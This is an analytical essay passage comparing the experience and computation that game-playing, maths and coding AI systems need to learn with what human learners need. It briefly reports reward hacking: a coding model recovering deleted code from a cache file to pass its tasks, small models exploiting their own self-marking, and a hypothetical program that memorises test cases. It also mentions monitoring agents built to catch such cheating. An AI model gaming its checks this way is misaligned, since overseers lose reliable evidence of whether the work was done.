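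The gap is larger in video games. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program, reached the top league of StarCraft II, a war game in which players build and command armies in real time. It first imitated 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play, and then trained in a league of 12 agents. DeepMind didn't report the league's practice in years, but the author of a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong worked it out from the published speeds:

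12 agents × 25,000 steps per second × 0.369 seconds of play per step × 44 days ≈ 4.2 × 10^11 seconds

That is about 13,300 years, or 1,100 for each agent. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) gives 60,000 years with no derivation and compares this with 23 years for a human professional, which makes people more than 2,500 times faster. The 23 years is deliberately high because it assumes 16 hours of StarCraft a day from birth to the age of 35. Our 15,000 to 30,000 hours is only 1.7 to 3.4 years of continuous play. Even the lower estimate of AlphaStar's practice is 4,000 to 8,000 times that.

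OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's bases. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) reports that the system beat the world champions after 180 days of training, during which it learned from about a million steps of play per second. At 7.5 steps per second of game time, this comes to about 66,000 years of play. The real figure is lower if the system learned from some steps more than once, or from both sides of the same game.

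OpenAI Five also learned a reduced version of the game. It could play only 17 of the 117 characters, and hand-written scripts chose the order in which it bought equipment. The researchers used their knowledge of the game to reward useful steps such as collecting gold, because a win at the end of a 45-minute game gives very little guidance.

| Program | Practice | Multiple of a professional's 15,000–30,000 hours |
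|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, on overtaking the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 2.5 million games | 80–170 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 29 million games | 1,000–1,900 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million games | 700–1,400 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | 1,500–2,900 |
| AlphaStar, whole league | 13,300 years | 3,900–7,800 |
| OpenAI Five | up to 66,000 years | up to 19,000–39,000 |

The board-game rows are based on an hour per game. Several of these programs ended up stronger than any person, so the full runs overstate what it would take to match a professional. The first row doesn't have this problem, and its ratio is still around a hundred.

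### Counting operations

To compare computation, we need a number for the brain. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that it does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second. The professional's study then takes

15,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 = 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP

or twice that, 1.1 × 10^23, for 30,000 hours.

Carey uses a figure of 1,860 petaflop/s-days for training AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) defines a petaflop/s-day as 10^15 operations per second for a day, or about 10^20 operations, so Carey's figure is about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI likewise counts AlphaGo Zero among the first two models to pass 10^23 FLOP.

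Estimates of training computation can be misleading if they leave out self-play. Epoch AI lists AlphaZero at 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, over a thousand times less than AlphaGo Zero. That is about what it takes to update the network, so it can't include playing the games. Evaluating one Go position with a network of AlphaZero's size takes roughly 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go with 800 evaluations per move, so if a game lasts 150 to 200 moves, the playing took about 4 to 6 × 10^22 FLOP. AlphaZero therefore used about as much computation to learn Go as a person does, though it would appear to have used several hundred times less if the playing were left out.

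KataGo needed much less computation. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) reports that KataGo's main training run produced superhuman networks in the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single V100 graphics chip. If the chips ran at a third of their peak speed of about 125 trillion operations per second, the run used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Wang and colleagues report that KataGo's developers later trained stronger networks for over 15,000 chip-days, which is around 5 × 10^22 FLOP under the same assumption.

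The verdict depends heavily on the number for the brain:

| Assumed speed of the brain | The professional's study | AlphaGo Zero (1.6 × 10^23) | AlphaZero, Go (about 5 × 10^22) | KataGo, 2019 (about 2 × 10^21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP per second | 5 × 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP | 150–300 times more | 50–90 times more | 2–4 times more |
| 10^15 FLOP per second | 5 × 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | 1.5–3 times more | 1–2 times less | 27–54 times less |
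| 10^17 FLOP per second | 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | 34–68 times less | 110–220 times less | 2,700–5,400 times less |

People learn Go with less computation than any of these programs if we use the lowest number, but with far more than all three if we use the highest. The result changes only because of the number chosen, since the programs are the same in every row.

The estimates that Carey cites vary even more than this, from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP per second, with a median of 10^18. But they are for simulating a brain, and a simulation may use most of its computation on chemistry that has little to do with thinking. Similarly, a pocket calculator needs very little computation to add two numbers, while a program that simulated each of its transistors would need far more. So the high estimates are probably weak evidence of how efficiently a brain learns.

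The worked example also counts all of the brain's computation as used for Go, including the parts that control breathing and posture, but it leaves out sleep and childhood. Davidson and Houlden estimate 30 years of human life at 10^24 FLOP, more than any of the three programs used.

AlphaGo Zero's figure also needs correcting, because it seems to describe the 40-day run, which went far beyond professional strength. If evaluations are counted as they were for AlphaZero, the first 2.5 million games of the shorter run took only about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. By the middle estimate for the brain, AlphaGo Zero therefore reached the top level with an eighth to a quarter of the professional's computation, although it played about a hundred times as many games.

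### Why the two comparisons disagree

A learner's total computation is a simple product:

total computation = amount of experience × computation per unit of experience

A program can have far more experience than a person without using more computation, if it uses very little per second of experience. OpenAI Five is the clearest example. Berner and colleagues put its training at 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is within the range for a human professional if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second. Over 66,000 years of play, that averages about 3 × 10^10 FLOP per second of the game, roughly 30,000 times less than the brain's assumed rate. OpenAI Five's network had 159 million weights, whereas Davidson and Houlden estimate that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons).

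Developers can also trade experience for computation, or the reverse. Each game of Go supplies only one result to learn from, however long the program searches for its moves. Wu therefore had KataGo search quickly on about three-quarters of its turns, so that it finished more games with the same computation. It learned to choose moves only from the remaining turns, where it searched thoroughly. With this and several other improvements, KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero, using about a fiftieth of the computation. It still played 4.2 million games, 140 to 280 times as many as our professional. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that the best balance may differ between games, because chess may benefit more from thoroughly searched positions than from more finished games.

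Bouchard's "2,500x" is a ratio of experience, while Davidson and Houlden's headroom estimate is about computation. They assume that training an AI able to automate AI research would take 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times their figure for a human lifetime. Bouchard's ratio would be the wrong input for their model, because a learner that needs thousands of times more experience than a human could still learn as much per FLOP as the brain does.

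The experience gap matters when practice is slow or expensive, and when opponents adapt. Bouchard reports that some top StarCraft players suspected AlphaStar's win rate had levelled off because the same few hundred experts kept playing it and learned to beat it. AlphaStar had stopped learning by then. To respond, it would have had to learn from a handful of losses, which thousands of years of simulated practice hadn't taught it to do.

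### Practising inside a learned model

In model-based RL, a program learns a world model and practises on the model's predictions, which can reduce its need for real experience. A tennis player does something similar when she imagines a return before trying it.

EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, learns video games this way. Its successor, EfficientZero V2 (2024), samples a limited number of actions, explores each briefly, and then concentrates its simulations on the most promising. It also revisits old experience with its latest model and policy, so it can learn something new from a move it made early in training.

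The usual test gives a program 100,000 steps, or about two hours of real-time play, in each of 26 Atari games. Researchers scale the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's score. According to the LessWrong post, EfficientZero V2 reached a median of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43. It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
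| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | about 70,000 |

Very large wins in a few games raise the mean. The program does best in games that reward fast reactions and give points often. People beat every deep RL program in the comparison in nine of the games, most of which require exploring a maze, waiting for the right moment or playing for a long time before scoring any points. So the experience gap has closed, and even reversed, for some simple games, but it remains wide for games where a player has to work out what to do.

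World models also work in Minecraft, a much larger game of digging and building. DreamerV3 (2023) was the first program to collect diamonds there from scratch, a task that takes thousands of decisions. Dreamer 4 (2025) did it without playing the real game. It learned a simulator from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, practised entirely inside it, and outperformed earlier imitation programs that had used 100 times as much data. It needed a record of key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of those hours to learn most of how actions change the game. Dreamer 4 therefore used experience much more efficiently, but people still supplied all 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time play.

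Practicing in a learned world model takes more computation per real step. Suppose a program imagines 30 steps before each of its 100,000 real ones. For two hours of real play, it also does 60 hours of imagined play. It has to run its networks for all of this play, as well as train the world model and reprocess old experience. The extra computation is worthwhile for a robot but helps much less in Go, where simulating moves already takes almost no computation. The same reasoning explains why AI developers have made little use of learned world models in training language models on code, where running the real program usually takes less computation than predicting what it would do.

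The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who has long argued that the brain uses a much better learning algorithm than today's AI, doubts that we can learn much from these results about the gap between AI and people. If somebody showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules of chess and could have played its other 40 million "in its head", Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. This seems right for measuring how much a learner gets out of each game, real or imagined, but an engineer with an expensive robot cares only about the number of real trials.

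### What people bring to a new game

People come to a new game with evolved brains and years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what others will do. A program like AlphaGo Zero starts with neither, so comparing hours of practice may mostly measure the person's head start. As the LessWrong author puts it, a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons come after nearly two decades of pretraining.

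Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much this head start helps by removing familiar cues from a simple platform game. They drew objects as plain blocks, hid which ladders and surfaces a player could use, made objects with the same function look different, and turned the game on its side so that gravity pulled sideways. Single changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers masked the main visual cues about objects all at once, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising moves. On a smaller version of the game, an RL agent did about as well without most of these cues as with them, since it had never relied on them, but it slowed down when objects with the same function no longer looked alike.

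Familiar cues gave people at least a tenfold advantage in that game. The full advantage of prior knowledge must be larger, because even without those cues, players knew that objects persist and that pressing a key does something. But we can't assume the same advantage in Go, where the stones are plain black and white discs and a beginner has no familiar objects, such as ladders, to recognise.

Evolution's contribution to human learning is also easy to overstate. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, less than a gigabyte of information, and only part of it concerns the brain, so it can't contain much knowledge of driving or Go. It could contain a very good learning algorithm and useful drives such as curiosity, but in that case the brain does learn efficiently, and evolution explains why. Finding that algorithm took an enormous search. Carey cites an estimate that simulating the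 evolution of nervous systems would take at least 3 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days, over a billion billion times the computation used to train AlphaGo Zero. AI researchers would have to find a comparable algorithm with less computation.

Byrnes replies that giving AI the same head start wouldn't close the gap. He says no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, then learn to drive from 30 hours of practice. If one existed, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The LessWrong author thinks it about 60% likely that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving, which is still hundreds of times longer than 30 hours. This is a guess about a system nobody has described building, and it would need over a thousand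 times more memory than the computer in a current Tesla has.

They also disagree about how much data a childhood contains. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. But the child also receives visual data. The LessWrong author estimates that the eyes send about 2.4 × 10^15 bits to the brain in 12 years, roughly 15 times the information in a large text collection for training AI. Byrnes answers that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are just as capable except where a task needs the missing sense. This is a strong reply, because if most of the sensory data can disappear with so little effect, its volume can't explain much of how people learn so fast.

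Language models also benefit from earlier learning. A pretrained model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software after reading the manual once. A fair comparison has to count earlier learning for both the person and the model, or for neither.

After its pretraining, DeepSeek's R1-Zero still made about 5.3 million attempts at practice problems, about 500 times as many as a contestant would make by solving 10,000 maths problems to prepare. In Go, the ratio is also in the hundreds.

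People also practise when they aren't playing. A chess player works through variations in her head, and the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, replays recent events. If imagined games count for EfficientZero, they should count for her too. Byrnes objects that someone absorbed in a memory has mostly stopped paying attention to the world, so rehearsal replaces other experience rather than adding to it. One commenter suggested that the brain might run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, which Byrnes finds implausible. To match AlphaGo Zero's first 2.5 million games, a Go player would need to play or imagine 19 games an hour, day and night, for 15 years.

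## Does self-generated experience raise learning efficiency, or does it pay for data with computation?

Go programs need far more games than a person does, but they may need no more computation. If this held for other skills, AI could learn from much more experience than a person gets in a lifetime without using more FLOP than a brain does. The larger estimates of headroom depend on something like this being true.

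### What the 4 to 10 OOMs consist of

Davidson and Houlden start with 10^24 FLOP, their figure for 30 years of human learning, and list ways to get more skill out of the same computation:

| Source of improvement | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| The brain gets too little data for its size | 10–100,000 | 1–5 |
| Little of its data is relevant to the job | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| The data could be of higher quality | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 |
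| Biology constrains the brain's algorithm | 3–100 | 0.5–2 |
| Some brains learn much better than others | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Better learning algorithms exist | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 |
| People can coordinate only through language | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |

Multiplied together, these factors come to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden find 14 extremely high and suspect they have counted some gains twice, so they lower the top of the range to 10. They say much of this is guesswork and point out that the gains would be far larger than any on record. The largest they cite is a 100-fold drop over three years in the computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-2.

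An AI researcher spends at most eight hours a day on relevant study, while a machine could study for all 24, which alone gives the factor of 3 for relevance. On quality, Davidson and Houlden argue that people learn much faster from an outstanding teacher, and that AI could prepare even better material, including demonstrations of work that no person can do.

Self-play has no row of its own, but the rows for too little data and for data quality depend on something like it. No human life supplies the missing volume of experience, and people can't give superhuman demonstrations. Together these two rows account for 1.5 to 7.5 OOMs before the cut. The relevance row depends less on self-play, because a developer can leave irrelevant data such as poetry out of training, although this makes the data shortage worse. The other four rows concern how well a learner uses its data, whatever the source.

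### How much experience the largest factor needs

The factor of 10 to 100,000 comes from the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers derived in 2022 by training language models of many sizes. It describes the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger network and more data:

C = 6 · N · D, with D = 20 · N

C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of data points, which are tokens for a language model. Training uses six operations per weight for each data point, about two to run the network and four to correct it.

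Davidson and Houlden give the brain 10^14 weights (its synapses) and 10^9 data points, one for each second of 30 years. The rule recommends 2 × 10^15 data points for a network that large, two million times as many. To find the best use of 10^24 FLOP, we can substitute the second equation into the first:

10^24 = 120 · N², so N ≈ 9 × 10^10 and D ≈ 1.8 × 10^12

The recommended network has about a thousandth as many weights as the brain has synapses, but it learns from roughly 2,000 times as much data. At one data point per second, a person would need about 58,000 years to go through it all.

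According to a calculation in Davidson and Houlden's appendix, a well-proportioned network could match the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. Taken literally, this is hard to believe. The remaining computation would be about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, enough to train 500 million weights on 10 billion tokens. GPT-2 had three times as many weights in 2019 and came nowhere near a human expert. A second of sight, sound and thought is also a very different data point from a token. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a completely different rule, and they treat their range as extra skill from fixed computation, not as the same skill from less.

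Some evidence suggests that learners with self-generated experience follow a similar rule. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained RL programs from scratch on two video games with computer-generated levels. The best network size grew roughly as C^0.43, so the best amount of experience grew roughly as C^0.57. A very large network with little experience would therefore be wasteful there too. The pattern was uneven in one of the games, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every environment has such a law.

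The Chinchilla rule treats data as free, but a learner that makes its own has to pay for it. Suppose it runs a network of its own size K times for every data point it trains on, whether to write an attempt, to search, or to produce attempts that it then throws away. Each run takes two operations per weight, so

C = (6 + 2K) · N · D

The ratio of 20 data points per weight stays the best one, because generating data, like training, takes computation in proportion to both N and D. With 10^24 FLOP in total, the learner can afford:

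| Network runs per data point (K) | Weights | Data points | OOMs of computation lost to generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (others supply the data) | 9.1 × 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^12 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.9 × 10^10 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 4.4 × 10^10 | 8.8 × 10^11 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 × 10^9 | 1.0 × 10^11 | 2.5 |

A language model that trains on everything it writes is close to the second row of the table. AlphaGo Zero, which used about a thousand network evaluations for each position it trained on, is in the last row. A search that heavy would use up 2.5 of the 1 to 5 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden expect from ending the data shortage. If the true figure were near the bottom of their range, generating the data would use up more than the entire gain, unless the search made each data point much more valuable.

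Davidson and Houlden write that their model may be too aggressive because developers might have to use a lot of computation to produce good data, which they didn't need to do in the past. In a footnote, they say that generating synthetic data should probably count as a way to increase effective training compute, meaning that it gets better capabilities from the same chips. Both remarks can be true if the data improves capabilities more than other uses of the same computation would.

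### How little a pass or fail result carries

The table above assumes that a self-generated data point teaches as much as one from human text. In RL on checkable tasks, the verifier may supply only a pass or a fail for a whole attempt. If the model succeeds with probability s, the result carries, on average,

H = −s · log₂ s − (1 − s) · log₂(1 − s)

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when s is 50%. When one attempt in 100 succeeds, it is only 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and another failure is no surprise.

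Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model gets from reinforcement learning and from pretraining. In pretraining, the model predicts each token and is corrected against the actual text. Identifying one token from a large vocabulary takes up to about 16 bits, and Ord estimates that a token still provides about 3 bits once the model can predict most text well. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate 10,000 tokens or more on a hard problem before it gets any feedback from the verifier.

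| Training | Success rate | Tokens per attempt | Most bits per token | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, later stages | – | – | 3 | – |
| Hard maths problem | 50% | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times less |
| Very hard maths problem | 1% | 10,000 | 0.000008 | 370,000 times less |
| Long software task | 50% | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 3 million times less |

On these figures, RL looks like an extremely inefficient way to learn. But bits are an imperfect measure of value, as Ord also explains. The number of bits in a signal is only an upper limit on what a model could learn from it, and some bits are more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment contains plenty of information that nobody needs, whereas one bit that shows whether a proof works may be very useful.

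A verifier can also give partial credit, which carries more than one bit of information. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes another way to get more information from each attempt. The model's attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, one error among hundreds of tool calls hardly affects the final reward. The training software therefore inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and measures how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint.

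Go is the best reason not to measure experience by bits alone. In its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, whose results came to at most 4.9 million bits, or about 600 kilobytes. Yet the program went from random play to superhuman strength. It used search to work out almost everything else from the rules, and Finzi and colleagues describe this kind of learnable structure.

GRPO has no search to supply a separate target for every step, so it learns much less from each result. Ord's figures are therefore a bigger concern for language models than for Go programs. Ord suspects that the lack of information mainly limits breadth, so models become very good at the tasks they practise but improve less at everything else.

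### What the scaling curves show

A more direct approach is to measure how much a model improves as developers use more computation for RL. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord read the slopes off OpenAI's published charts. With 100 times as much RL, the o1 model's score on the AIME maths contest rose from about 33% to 66%. Letting the trained model think for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. At the slope of the RL chart, the same gain would take 10,000 times as much RL. The training curve of o1's successor, o3, fits this estimate. Its score rose from 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much RL.

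Ord then combined these slopes with older estimates of the gains from pretraining. On those figures, a millionfold increase in RL compute would match the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

At first, developers could still get gains from RL with little extra total computation, because RL started so small. If a developer raises RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining computation, total computation goes up by only 9%. Once RL uses as much computation as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in November 2025 that gains from RL for little extra computation would run out after RL grew by another factor of 10 to 100. AI's 2026 results in mathematics came after this forecast, though developers haven't said how much RL contributed to them.

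Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is weak, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the axis of its original chart and the slope depends on a handful of points. Better algorithms can also make the curve steeper. In one comparison, a newer RL recipe gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in computation, though the comparison was run at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

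That recipe comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on measuring such curves. They found that the share of new maths problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling the score approaches, C is the computation used for RL, C_mid is the computation that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, a run that uses ten times C_mid achieves 99% of the possible gain. Another tenfold increase adds less than 1%.

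The curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-weight model closely predicted the score at 100,000. But the ceiling depends on the training setup and the model. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one experiment, and a larger model had a much higher ceiling, overtaking the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of its RL computation. The models also practised repeatedly on a fixed set of about 53,000 maths problems, so part of the levelling off may come from exhausting that set.

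Zheng and colleagues used games with computer-generated levels, and their programs kept improving. They treated each test level as a match won by the program with the higher score, and converted the results into Elo ratings. A tenfold increase in computation added 224 points in one game and 241 in the other, which means the stronger program did better on almost 80% of levels. The trend held over the whole range they used to fit it, from 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP. These gains aren't directly comparable with gains in a maths score, because an Elo rating has no maximum equivalent to 100%.

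Even without a ceiling on performance, each equal step in skill takes ten times as much compute as the last. A learner therefore can't gain several orders of magnitude in skill per FLOP just by running the same loop for longer. Pretraining also has steeply diminishing returns, so this doesn't make RL the worse choice.

Developers have nevertheless moved a lot of computation into RL. DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero used 3.75% as much computation as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Ord reports that in July 2025 a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI showed roughly equal computation for RL and pretraining in its Grok 4 model. Cursor says that 85% of the computation behind Composer 2.5 went into additional training and RL on top of an open model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but this includes further pretraining on code, so the share for RL alone is lower. These figures suggest that developers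 find RL worthwhile, but a company that has run short of good human data might use RL even if it yielded little improvement for the computation used.

### Where practice could save computation

A learner can aim self-generated experience at its own weaknesses, so this experience can do more than replace missing data. Suppose a model fails at one kind of problem in 100. Random practice uses 99 of every 100 attempts on problems the model can already solve, so perfectly aimed practice might seem 100 times more efficient.

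Whether self-generated experience raises learning efficiency or just substitutes computation for data depends on how the model finds its weak spots. Generating an attempt takes two operations per weight per token, and training on it takes six. Attempting 100 problems and training on every attempt therefore takes 800 units of computation, if the attempts are equally long. If only one attempt is useful, training on that one alone reduces the total to 206 units, about a quarter as much. To save much more, the learner has to predict which problems will be useful before attempting them.

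A simple record of past results helps in choosing which problems to train on. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem that their model solved at least 90% of the time, which raised the highest performance training could reach and used computation more efficiently. Learned proposers, such as Cowsik and colleagues' program generator, go further by creating the problems.

Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems partway through RL, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as training went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. The model found ways to cheat, once by recovering part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Cursor used monitoring agents to find such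 cases, which also takes computation.

Search adds a second possible gain, because it sometimes finds better moves than a professional would play, and no number of ordinary human games contains those moves. A larger amount of weaker data can't always replace a smaller amount of better data, so the data in the last row of the table of generation costs may still be worth generating.

The computation needed to reach a given level of play has also fallen. By the estimates in the previous section, KataGo's main run in 2019 produced superhuman Go networks with roughly 25 times less computation (1.4 OOMs) than AlphaZero used for Go. The ratio is approximate because the two programs weren't exactly equal in strength. Software progress has therefore made self-play much more efficient, but this doesn't show that self-play needs less computation than learning from people does.

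### Counting every FLOP

To tell a gain in efficiency from a purchase of data, we can count all the computation:

total = pretraining + proposing problems + attempts + search + checking + updates

Failed attempts also use computation, and they may be most of the attempts. The *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the computation budget, then levels off. Checking an answer takes almost no computation when a program compares two numbers, but much more when the verifier is another neural network. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the computation used for checking when it compares ways of dividing a fixed RL budget.

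The test is whether a learner with self-generated experience becomes more skilled than one that uses the same total computation in the best other way, usually by training on more human data. If the first learner is more skilled, practice has raised skill per FLOP. If the two are equally skilled, practice has replaced human data without requiring extra computation. If the first is less skilled, the developer has used extra computation to make up for the missing data. Both learners should also get the same amount of thinking time when tested.

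**Go and chess.** We can do only part of this test for Go with published numbers. We know roughly how much compute the self-play programs used, but nobody has published the strength of a Go program trained on human games alone with 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP.

A much better comparison comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on human games from the website Lichess. They then trained the models on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and finally by RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 only if every move of its solution was right. The researchers counted the FLOP for all three stages and looked for the best way to divide each compute budget among them.

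When the compute budget is small, nearly all of it should go to training on human games. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million weights. From all their runs, Shen and colleagues estimated that the best share would reach about 28% at the budget where the best model size is 680 million weights. A mixture of human games and RL beat human games alone with the same total compute, so practice made better use of compute here. This comparison leaves out the work of preparing 156,000 puzzles with known solutions.

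However, the result depends on how skill is measured. RL raised the models' accuracy on a single attempt, but when the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, the larger ones gained almost nothing from RL, and further pretraining was often a better use of compute.

**Mathematics.** R1-Zero's RL used 3.75% as many GPU-hours as pretraining and raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. The same amount of extra pretraining could hardly have had such an effect, because under the Chinchilla rule it would have allowed a network and a dataset each less than 2% larger. The percentage would probably be even lower if measured in FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20% of their peak speed during RL, compared with 15 to 35% during pretraining.

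But R1-Zero also learned to write much longer solutions, which take more computation every time the model is used. Ord compared an Anthropic model that reasons at length with the earlier model it was probably built from. With answers of equal length, the reasoning model was only slightly better, and most of its advantage came from writing answers about 30 times longer. Part of what looks like more efficient learning is therefore computation moved from training to use. The computation needed to reach a given score does fall over time. Epoch AI reports that one OpenAI model used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, in April 2025, and that a different OpenAI model used only 5 million that December.

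RL needs little compute partly because of the pretraining before it, and a developer who skipped pretraining would not get the same gains. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment with a 1-billion-weight maths model and found that longer pretraining led to faster improvement during RL and a higher score after it. Rush likewise found in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better pretraining improved the results of RL for Cursor's coding model.

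Later gains cost far more. Ord's slope implies that a developer whose RL spending already matches its pretraining spending would pay 5.5 times as much in total to gain about 16 more percentage points on AIME. Whether this passes the test depends on what more pretraining would achieve for the same money, and the leading developers don't publish that comparison.

To relate R1-Zero to Davidson and Houlden's factors, we would also need to know how much more pretraining the base model would have needed to score 77.9% without RL. If it would have needed 1,000 times as much, RL would have contributed three orders of magnitude on that test. DeepSeek didn't measure this, and a large factor on contest problems wouldn't imply the same factor for AI research.

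For coding, the published numbers show how much compute developers use, but not how much they gain from it. Cursor's 85% figure comes without an absolute FLOP count and doesn't separate RL from further pretraining. A proper test would train one copy of Kimi K2.5 as Cursor did and another on more human code, using the same number of FLOP for each, then give both the same unfamiliar tasks. The FLOP count for Cursor's method would have to include creating the synthetic tasks, running their tests and watching for cheating.

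## What happens where answers cannot be checked?

Go, contest maths and much of programming suit self-generated experience because a program can score every attempt. Most work has no such program, for reasons that vary.

### Four kinds of missing check

An essay has no agreed right answer. Two good editors can disagree about whether an opening works, and no later event will show which of them is right. A developer who wants to reward good essays therefore has to decide whose taste to use.

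The results of a research programme can be checked, but often only years later. A laboratory that invests in a new kind of battery may not learn for ten years whether that was a good choice. By then thousands of decisions have contributed to the result, and one success or failure gives very little information about any of them.

No system can establish whether a drug works by computation alone. Somebody eventually has to give the drug to patients, because its effect on their bodies is a contingent fact, like the melting point of iron.

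Weak software tests are a different problem, because a check exists but a program can pass it without doing the task. Suppose the tests for a sorting program try only three lists. A program that stores those three lists in sorted order and returns the matching one will pass every test, and RL will reinforce it as strongly as it would reinforce a program that sorts.

Real tasks often mix these problems, and solving one can create another. It can take years to see whether a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so researchers may measure whether tumours shrink instead. This gives a faster answer but is a weaker test, because a drug can shrink tumours without prolonging anyone's life.

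### Why checking has to be easier than solving

A model learns from its own attempts only if something can pick out the better ones. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines the generation-verification gap, which measures how well a verifier does this. In its simplest form, the gap is

gap = J(attempts the verifier keeps) − J(all attempts)

where J is the average quality. Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers right, and three different checkers decide which ones to keep for training:

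| Checker | Right answers it accepts | Wrong answers it accepts | Share of kept answers that are right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly accurate | 90% | 10% | 79% | +49 points |
| Uninformative | 80% | 80% | 30% | 0 |
| Fooled by fluent mistakes | 60% | 80% | 24% | −6 points |

The first checker is very useful even though it makes many mistakes. The second gives the model nothing to learn from, and the third makes the model worse. The model's attempts also have to differ, because even a perfect checker can't separate better answers from worse ones if the model always writes its single most likely answer.

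One model can both write answers and check them, as long as checking is easier. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 24 from 3, 5 and 9 takes some searching, but it is easy to confirm that 3 × 5 + 9 works. Small models marked their own solutions and were rewarded according to those marks. A model that had already learned to follow instructions improved from just over 60% correct to over 80%. In models without that training, the marks became less accurate after about 200 steps, as the models began to exploit their own marking, but the accuracy of the marks then recovered.

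Essays may also be easier to judge than to write, since people who can't write a good essay can often recognise one. But how much easier depends on the reader, and a model that writes badly because it has poor taste will also judge badly.

### Agreement among attempts

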